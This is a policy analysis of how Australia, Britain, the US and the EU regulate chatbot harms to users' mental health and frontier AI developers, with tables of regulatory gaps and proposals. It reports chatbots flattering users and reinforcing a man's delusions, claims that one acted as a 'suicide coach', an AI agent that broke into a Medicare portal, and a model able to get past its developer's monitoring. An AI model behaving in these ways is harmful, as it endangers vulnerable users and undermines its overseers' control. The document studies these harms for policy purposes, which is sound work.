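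California's law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its capabilities, such as keeping up a relationship over many conversations, so it may cover a general-purpose chatbot however the company advertises it.

The table applies the three tests to the man's case in each country.

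| Body | Duty that covers his case | Power over the company | Data on similar cases | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia:** AI Safety Institute | Yes, to monitor harm | None | Only what companies and regulators share | **Gap:** no power, little data |
| TGA | No, unless the maker claims a medical purpose | Strong, but only over therapeutic products | Injury reports about devices | **Gap:** no duty |
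| eSafety Commissioner, current codes | No; they focus on children and listed content | Fines up to A$49.5 million | Can demand information | **Gap:** no duty |
| eSafety Commissioner, new law | Unclear for delusions; yes if a chatbot encourages suicide | Fines up to 5% of revenue or more | Companies' risk assessments | **Possible gap** from late 2027 |
| ACCC | Only if the company misled customers or broke another consumer rule | Court action, demands for documents | No reports of gradual mental harm | **Gap:** limited duty, little data |
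| Information Commissioner | Only for misuse of personal information | Investigations and court action | Privacy complaints | **Gap:** no duty |
| **UK:** AI Security Institute | Studies emotional reliance by its own choice | None | Surveys and experiments | **Gap:** no power |
| Ofcom | No; for adults, mainly illegal content | Fines up to 10% of revenue | Can demand information from services it regulates | **Gap:** no duty |
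| Medical device, consumer and privacy regulators | Only for medical claims, unfair selling or misuse of data | Strong in their own fields | Little on ordinary chatbots | **Gap:** limited duty |
| **US:** CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | No; mostly national security | None | Voluntary tests | **Gap:** no duty or power |
| FDA | No, unless the maker intends a medical use | Strong over devices | Injury reports about devices | **Gap:** no duty |
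| FTC | Only for unfair or deceptive practices | Court action, orders for information | An inquiry focused on minors | **Partial gap** |
| State attorneys general | Depends on the state | Court action | Complaints and investigations | **Gap in some states** |

If the chatbot had urged the man to kill himself, several rows of the table would show better protection. The new Australian duty would cover him from late 2027, and so would the British law once ministers extend it. The rules most often fail to cover adults whose chatbots make them dependent or feed their delusions.

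### Why the law misses this harm

Whether a product counts as a medical device usually depends on the maker's intended purpose, which regulators judge from the label, instructions, advertising and similar evidence. Suppose two companies build apps on the same model. One advertises its app as a treatment for depression, and the other sells a general assistant. A depressed user might get the same reply from both, but only the first app is likely to be a medical device.

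This rule makes sense because a company needs to know which laws apply to a product before selling it. If actual use decided what counts as a medical device, search engines, diaries and telephones might all qualify. The regulator would also have to ask for evidence that a general assistant works as a treatment, even though its maker never claimed that it does.

The rule works badly for chatbots because so many people use them for a purpose the company disclaims. Data & Society, an American research institute, argues in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that language models regularly function as mental health tools and that this complicates the idea of intended use. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis show that it knows about this use, but knowing about a use is not the same as intending it.

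The rule also discourages developers from adding good mental health safeguards and advertising them, because doing so risks having their product classified as a medical device. Only telling users not to seek medical advice from the product is legally safer. Law360, a legal news service, reports that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence. Companies may be sincere in adopting such policies, but a person in distress is unlikely to have read them.

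Even therapy chatbots have been difficult to regulate. In November 2025 the FDA asked an expert committee how it should regulate mental health devices that use generative AI. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes members as shocked by the questions and at times lost for words. According to the National Law Review, they discussed what clinical evidence a maker should have to provide and how it should monitor software that changes after release. General-purpose chatbots raise the same problems and change more often.

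Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on chatbots and delusions, recommends that the law give therapy products and general-purpose models separate designations, which would make it clearer which products must prove that they work. But JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between chatbots sold as companions and others that people use for companionship, since the risks come from the technology and its design. These positions are compatible if separate designations mean different duties for each kind of product, but the man is no better off if general-purpose chatbots get no duties.

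Online safety law has a different weakness in that it mostly targets harmful content. A filter can recognise instructions for self-harm, but it is much less likely to stop a chatbot from telling the man that a number plate is "an interesting coincidence", or from asking the next evening whether he has seen it again. Each reply could pass a moderator's check, but the harm comes from hundreds of them in a row.

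JCOTS therefore recommends that laws target design features instead of content. It names sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), human-like design, tricks that prolong a conversation, and weak ways of ending one. The Australian draft also lists design features, but they come from social media: endless feeds, recommendations, view counts, and disappearing posts. The list is open-ended, so the commissioner could argue that it includes a chatbot's flattery. However, the draft expressly protects only children from harmful design features.

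JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both adults and minors. Protecting children first makes political sense, and they may well be more vulnerable, but JCOTS also notes that there is limited scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots. The focus on minors therefore rests more on caution and several terrible cases than on proof that adults are safe. The Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* reports that witnesses told a Senate inquiry that a duty of care could protect people of every age.

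### Whether existing law and the courts are enough

The case against more regulation is strongest for adults. An adult has the right to hold strange beliefs and talk about them in private, and a regulator that decides which beliefs a chatbot may discuss has great power over speech. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argues that protecting children must not become an excuse to give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech. The law firm Mallesons also warned that a duty of care this broad could discourage free expression. In the United States, the White House prefers what its March 2026 AI framework calls "lighter touch" regulation.

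Australia has also only just changed its law, and nobody knows yet how the commissioner will use it. Trying the new duty for a few years before adding to it would be reasonable. The tests with simulated users showed that companies have improved their newest models without any such duty.

The new Australian law will also let individuals and groups sue a provider if a breach of the duty causes them loss or damage. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, points out that the original plan aimed only to prevent harm and gave victims no dedicated right to compensation. Courts will be able to award damages, including for emotional distress, or order a company to apologise or change what it does. Adults will have six years to bring a claim.

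The man would still have a difficult case. *Called It* reports that a claimant must show that the provider failed in its duty and the failure substantially contributed to the harm. The government's explanatory notes add that a single harmful interaction does not prove a breach. His weeks of conversations would help because they show a pattern. The company would reply that he was already ill, was isolated, and had ignored its warnings, and it might be right about all three. He also can't sue under this law for anything that happened in 2026, because the duty hadn't started.

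The new right may not last either. Faisal reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if elected in 2028, which could be only months after it takes effect.

American families have sued without waiting for new laws, and JCOTS notes that OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. Law360 describes claims that the company had released an addictive version of ChatGPT that sometimes acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to calm dangerous situations and guide people to real-world support. Lawsuits can uncover facts because a court can order a company to produce internal messages and test results that no regulator has asked for. However, lawyers are far more likely to take a case about a death than one about a man who lost his job, and a settlement may keep the evidence private.

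A right to compensation is also worth little if the company has no money. Called It reports that 42 American attorneys general are trying to stop a bankruptcy court from approving a sale of Character.AI's chats. People who confided in its characters may have their conversations sold and may not be paid any damages.

Existing law and the new duty, once it begins, may well be enough to deal with a chatbot that encourages suicide. They don't do enough to protect adults with delusions or dependence, partly because the rules are unclear but mainly because no public body counts the cases. Without those counts, a regulator can't judge whether the lighter approach is working.

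### Reporting harm before anyone sues

Participants in the Black Dog Institute's meeting wanted a national system for reporting harms from mental health technologies, with a central database. They also asked for minimum safety standards and a government-backed mark for products that meet them. The National Mental Health Consumer Alliance, which represents people with mental illness, wanted enforced standards, with consequences for companies that break them.

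If "mental health technologies" means only products sold for mental health, the database would leave out general-purpose chatbots and repeat the TGA's problem. The participants discussed these chatbots, so they probably meant to include them, but a law based on their proposal would have to do so explicitly.

Stanford SPIRALS calls for another kind of report, in which companies disclose how their models perform in evaluations and what safety procedures they have, and for outside auditors to have access to the models. The safety institute would learn from such reports what a company tested, but not what happened to the man, because his case is an incident rather than a test result. A reporting system would need both kinds of report, and JCOTS found that commercial chatbots currently lack both independent safety testing and incident reporting.

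The reports about people could follow the model of medicine, where a doctor can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. For a chatbot, the report could give the product, the dates, whether the memory feature was on, what the chatbot encouraged and what happened to the patient. A psychiatrist could write this in ten minutes without attaching the conversation. In an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 35 per cent of psychologists already had patients who used chatbots as an additional mental health professional.

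Such a system would miss most cases. If 200 Australians a year went to hospital after conversations like the man's, and clinicians reported one in 20, the database would receive ten reports. Nobody could tell from these how common the harm is. But if eight of the ten involved the same product and arrived in the month after an update, the institute would have good reason to test it.

Coincidence is a bigger problem than missing reports. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey in the JCOTS report. Even if chatbots had no effect on mental illness, roughly half of newly psychotic adults might therefore have used one, so a count of patients who used a chatbot would mean almost nothing. The reports would have to record what the chatbot did, and someone would have to compare the rates before and after a product change.

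Companies should have to report too, but only serious events they learn about, such as a death or a hospital stay. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would send more than half a million reports a week, more than any agency could read. But under a narrow rule, a company could avoid reporting harm by not looking for it. Australia could reduce this problem by requiring chatbot companies to accept complaints from relatives, and the September draft would have let the commissioner set rules for complaints processes. The Greens have also long campaigned for a digital complaints ombudsman, an independent office that could take the sister's complaint if the company ignored it.

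The measures under way would each help with a different part of the problem.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | What it would close | What it leaves open for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian online safety codes | In force since March | Some harmful content, mainly for children | Delusions and dependence |
| Australian digital duty of care | Passed; starts in late November 2027 at the earliest | Encouragement of suicide; no right to compensation | Dependence, and possibly delusions |
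| Extension of UK online safety law | Announced; ministers had not used their new power by October | Illegal content from chatbots outside the current law | Harmful replies that are legal |
| US state chatbot laws | Passed in 16 states in 2026 by the end of July | Some emotional harms, depending on the state | People in states without such laws |
| FTC inquiry | Began in September 2025 | Some missing data, mostly on minors | No remedy by itself |
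| National reporting of harms | Proposed in Australia | Missing data on people of all ages | No power to act on the reports |

Reporting is the cheapest of these measures and interferes least with what people may say to a chatbot. It would also provide some of the missing evidence. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, observes that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. Those would take years, but a reporting form could be ready in months.

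Australia would still have to decide who receives the form. The TGA has long experience handling reports of suspected side effects, and the AI Safety Institute has staff who can test models. The eSafety Commissioner will have the power to order changes. As with incidents involving AI agents, a single contact point could pass every report to all three, even when the product turns out not to be a medical device.

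## Which body should hold legal powers over AI developers

Whoever receives reports of harm from chatbots will eventually need something from the company that trained the model, such as test results, an old version or a fix. In Australia and Britain, the institutes can only ask for these things, and few of the regulators that could demand them have staff who can examine a frontier model. In late 2026 both countries were debating who should hold new powers over developers.

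A government has three main options. It can keep an advisory institute beside its existing regulators, as Australia and Britain do now. It can add a regulator for frontier AI and leave the science to the institute, as Australia proposed on 10 November 2026. Or one body can both evaluate models and enforce rules, as the European Union's AI Office does.

| Power over a frontier developer | Advisory institute and existing regulators (Australia and Britain now) | Institute and new frontier regulator (Australia's proposal) | One body (EU AI Office) |
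|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access to a model | Nobody in general; a sector regulator may demand evidence for a case in its own field | Unclear; companies would need independent evaluations | The office, including access to source code |
| Require a report | Sector regulators, under their own laws | The regulator, for incidents | The office, for serious incidents and on request |
| Impose a penalty | Sector regulators or courts | The regulator; amounts not yet set | The European Commission, which the office belongs to |
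| Stop a release | Nobody beforehand; some regulators can act against a product on sale | Unclear | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a launch doesn't need its approval |

### What an adviser can do without powers

An advisory institute is quick to set up because it needs staff and a budget but no new law. Australia's institute, which Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* describes as a "technical and coordination hub", was testing models within months of its announcement. The EU took more than five years to get a body with full powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model in August 2026.

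An adviser can also have a lot of influence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, which is faster access than most regulators get. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

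*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but warns that its way of working is under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. In September, the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, which showed how fragile this goodwill is. A British law might have helped, because a company with a legal duty to Britain would have had a good reason to decline the request.

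### Australia's proposed regulator

The Medicare portal incident led to the Australian proposal. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the proposal would apply to companies that develop "the most technologically advanced models" and want to operate in Australia. A company near the edge of that definition could not tell whether the law covered it, so the legislation will need a clearer test.

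The government announced six obligations. According to White, the package includes requirements for companies to:

- strengthen their cyber security;
- assess the risks of their systems;
- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
- have third parties evaluate their models;
- publish safety and security frameworks, with continuing disclosures;
- notify the regulator of incidents promptly.

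These are mostly duties to check and disclose. None of them, as described, sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Unless the final law says otherwise, a developer could evaluate a model, publish an alarming result, notify the regulator and still release it.

The value of the third-party evaluations will depend on who chooses the evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, it has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. The regulator could prevent this by approving evaluators and receiving their full results directly. The institute could do some of the work itself, but it is too small to evaluate every frontier model.

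White reports that the new regulator would monitor compliance and work with the institute on technical oversight. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, but Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, notes that the government has not specified the civil penalties. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes ministers as trying to punish companies for poor safety without discouraging them from investing.

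The timetable is also uncertain. EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing the law, while Mills wrote 11 days later that legislation was expected in early 2027. If Parliament passed the law by mid-2027 and gave companies a year to prepare, as it did with the digital duty of care, the obligations would start in mid-2028.

Parliament may yet widen the proposal. Both houses set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) says the committee's remit includes consumer protection and whether existing laws are adequate, and that its report was due on 30 November.

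### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has no comparable bill. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified what they saw as ten gaps. The table pairs these gaps with examples that are not the committee's own.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Nobody has decided how good at hacking a public model may be |
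| Legal powers to get access to models | AISI could not insist on seeing new American models in September |
| Independent checks of safety claims | A developer can call its model safe without letting anyone verify it |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model |
| Evidence of safety before release | A company can launch first and publish its tests later |
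| Mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia what it had found |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop simulated attacks, but could only publish the result |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded |
| Liability and redress | A family may be unable to show which company caused a harm |
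| Protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports ignored warnings may lose their job |

Filling all ten gaps would take more than one law, and the committee recommends five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention.

The case for a regulator separate from AISI starts with the voluntary cooperation and access to talented people that the committee credits for the institute's work so far and wants the government to protect. The committee also holds that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. On this view, scientists can report, for example, that a model finds software flaws faster than most professionals do, but someone with democratic authority has to decide whether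 the public should have it.

The government had apparently not published a formal reply by early December. By convention it has two months, so a reply is due around 18 January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out principles for AI that included human control, transparency and independent verification. The committee's chair wrote that its report had already contained many of them (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents human control as the core principle on which countries should agree.

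Independent verification requires a body to carry it out, and the government has put off choosing one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will seek common standards through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency before they introduce a dedicated law at home. In September, Narayan (2026) told the committee that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

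International agreement is worth seeking because American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, as the committee itself notes. But the G20 leaders do not meet until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for them to act. In the meantime, Britain could give AISI a right of access without making a treaty harder to negotiate.

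### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, including hiring software and other high-risk products. But if the same company develops both the model and the product, the office also has a national authority's powers over the product, so it could examine ChatGPT as well as the model inside it. A national authority would normally supervise a start-up's wellbeing app built on the same model.

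The AI Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

To enforce these duties, the office can first demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer must give access when the Commission requires it. The Commission can then order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit would be €900 million.

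| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The rules for high-risk systems follow a different timetable, and the EU has moved to delay many of them until December 2027. So for a while, the EU will have stronger powers over the developer of a model than over many of the firms that use it to make decisions about people.

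The Commission has held its full powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether they work. The office also combines testing and enforcement less fully than the law suggests. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluations and related work. An independent scientific panel can also alert it to a dangerous model, so some of its scientific advice comes from people who don't enforce the law.

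### Whether companies would still share their models

A developer that gives AISI a model without safeguards is showing it the product at its worst. If AISI could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and its engineers would stop mentioning problems unless asked. AISI also has to keep on good terms with developers while political pressure on them grows. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation increase.

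This is a serious argument for separation, but the evidence for it is indirect. AISI has found many weaknesses under voluntary agreements, and nobody knows how many it would have found with legal powers. Developers have other reasons to cooperate. They get free testing by experts, and by cooperating they may persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary. The second reason will disappear once a law exists, whichever body enforces it.

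Giving legal powers to a separate regulator doesn't keep companies open with the institute if the regulator can collect the institute's files. Suppose a developer tells the institute in confidence that its model can get past the company's own monitoring. If the institute must pass this on, the developer will treat the two bodies as one. If it may not, its officials could know about a danger for weeks without being able to tell the regulator, which has the power to act. A workable rule would require the institute to pass on any finding of serious danger at once, and the regulator to gather its own evidence before fining anyone.

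One body can hold the power to demand access while another holds the power to punish. After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can compel people to produce evidence, but it can't fine an airline or write a safety rule. It sends recommendations to the transport department, which must respond within 90 days. A country could similarly give its AI safety institute a legal right to test models but no power to penalise developers, and require a regulator to respond publicly to its findings. Developers would be less open with such an institute than with a friendly adviser, but another government could not cut off the institute's access by asking them to stop cooperating.

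Separating the advisory and regulatory roles also protects the science. AISI told Burnham that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. That is a useful warning from an adviser, but a regulator would struggle to defend a fine based on it in court. A body that does both jobs may be tempted to report only what it can prove, and may be slow to find fault with a model it has already cleared.

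Medicines regulation shows that these problems are manageable. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration both assesses evidence about drugs and medical devices and enforces the law on them. A company must submit its data before it can sell a new drug, so the regulator doesn't depend on manufacturers' goodwill. An AI regulator that couldn't keep products off the market in this way would have more to lose if a company refused to cooperate.

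### Experts and delay

The best argument for a single body is that very few people can do this work. Suppose Australia could hire 30 suitable engineers and each full evaluation needed a team of ten. One body could test three models at once. Two bodies with 15 engineers each could test only two models between them, because each would have five engineers left over. The country would lose a third of its testing capacity.

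A separate regulator could avoid most of this loss by using the institute's engineers. It wouldn't need a second laboratory, but it would need a few engineers of its own, because it has to understand test results to tell when a company is misrepresenting them. Australia's proposal, under which the institute and regulator would work together, would allow this arrangement.

The second drawback of separation is delay. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out only four days before the model was due to be available for anyone to download. If a separate British regulator had then needed a week to check the results, it would have finished three days too late. A single body could have issued an order straight after the test.

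Such an order might not have achieved much, since Moonshot AI is a Chinese company and people in Britain could have downloaded the model from servers abroad. But four days could matter for models from companies that sell in Britain. The law could let the regulator issue a short emergency order based on the institute's findings alone, then require a full review within, say, 14 days.

Combining the bodies doesn't guarantee quick action either. The Commission has to consult a board of national representatives before the AI Office evaluates a model, and it must let a company defend itself before fining it. Any country with proper legal safeguards will need similar steps.

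### Cost, duplication and state power

Australia has not published a budget for its regulator. At the earlier estimate of A$250,000 per specialist, 40 staff would cost A$10 million a year, more than the institute's average annual budget. The government could charge developers a fee, as regulators in other industries often do, but a flat fee would be a much greater burden for a young Australian company than for Google.

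Developers could also face the same tests several times. A model sold in Australia, Britain, Europe and the United States might go through four rounds of hacking tests, each with slightly different rules. Australia could accept results from AISI or the EU if it could see the methods and full scores. Its own engineers would then test what other countries have not, such as whether a chatbot directs a distressed person to an Australian crisis line.

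Australia also has less bargaining power than the EU. A developer is unlikely to abandon a market of about 450 million people, but it might delay its newest model in a country of 28 million to avoid an expensive test. Australians would wait longer for a useful product while criminals elsewhere could still use it against them. Ministers argue that clear rules will build trust and attract investment. That may be true of investors who want predictable rules, but it is a poor reason to expect every developer to accept costly local tests.

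A more basic objection is that the state would gain too much power. A body with access to unreleased models, links to intelligence agencies and the power to stop a launch could protect a favoured company, or press a developer to change its chatbot's answers about the government. The danger is greater if the same officials choose the test, judge the result and set the punishment. Separating these roles would help a little, but published reasons for decisions, time limits on emergency orders and a right of appeal to a court would help more. All three arrangements could include these safeguards.

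### Testing the proposals on a mental-health case

The case of the 45-year-old Australian whose chatbot strengthened his delusion is a useful test of these proposals because it involves no weapon, cyberattack or escaped agent. White quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as wanting more collaboration among Australian bodies. White lists the Australian Signals Directorate and two cyber security offices, but no health, consumer or online safety body.

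| Proposal | Could it reach his case? |
|---|---|
| Australia: risk assessments | Only if companies must assess psychological harm |
| Australia: independent evaluations | Yes, if the regulator requires tests with simulated users in distress |
| Australia: incident reports | Possibly, depending on the definition of an incident |
| Australia: security controls | No |
| UK committee: definitions of acceptable harm | Yes, if they include serious harm to mental health |
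| UK committee: access to models and power to halt | Only if the definitions cover this harm |
| UK committee: duty to prevent harm | Probably, if "harm" includes psychological harm |
| UK committee: liability and digital rights | Probably; these could give a person like him a remedy |

The Australian definition of an incident could matter a great deal because it may include "misaligned behaviour". OpenAI has written rules for how its models should respond to signs of psychosis, so a model that repeatedly broke them would be misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word. A regulator that works mainly on rogue agents might interpret the term more narrowly. Parliament could settle the question by naming serious psychological harm in the law.

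The EU has gone further. Its voluntary code for developers of the most powerful models counts serious harm to a person's mental health as a possible serious incident, with a report due within 15 days. The developer would first have to learn of the harm and find that its model had contributed to it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers effects on public health, but only where they could spread widely. One man's illness would not meet that test, though a fault affecting thousands of users might.

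A frontier regulator could also miss him if he used an app from a small company that rents its model, because the Australian obligations would apply to the model's developer and perhaps not to the company that added the memory feature. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body with real powers over the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a body could follow a complaint from the app back to the model, but it would have to supervise far more companies and would need many more staff than a regulator for a handful of frontier developers.

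Australia could get much of the same benefit without making the new regulator responsible for the whole problem. The regulator could require frontier developers to test how their models respond to delusions and dependence, and pass the results to the eSafety Commissioner, who will enforce the digital duty of care against chatbot companies of every size. The man's sister would then complain to the commissioner, who could check whether the model's developer already knew about the fault. This would work only if the duty of care turns out to cover adults with delusions.
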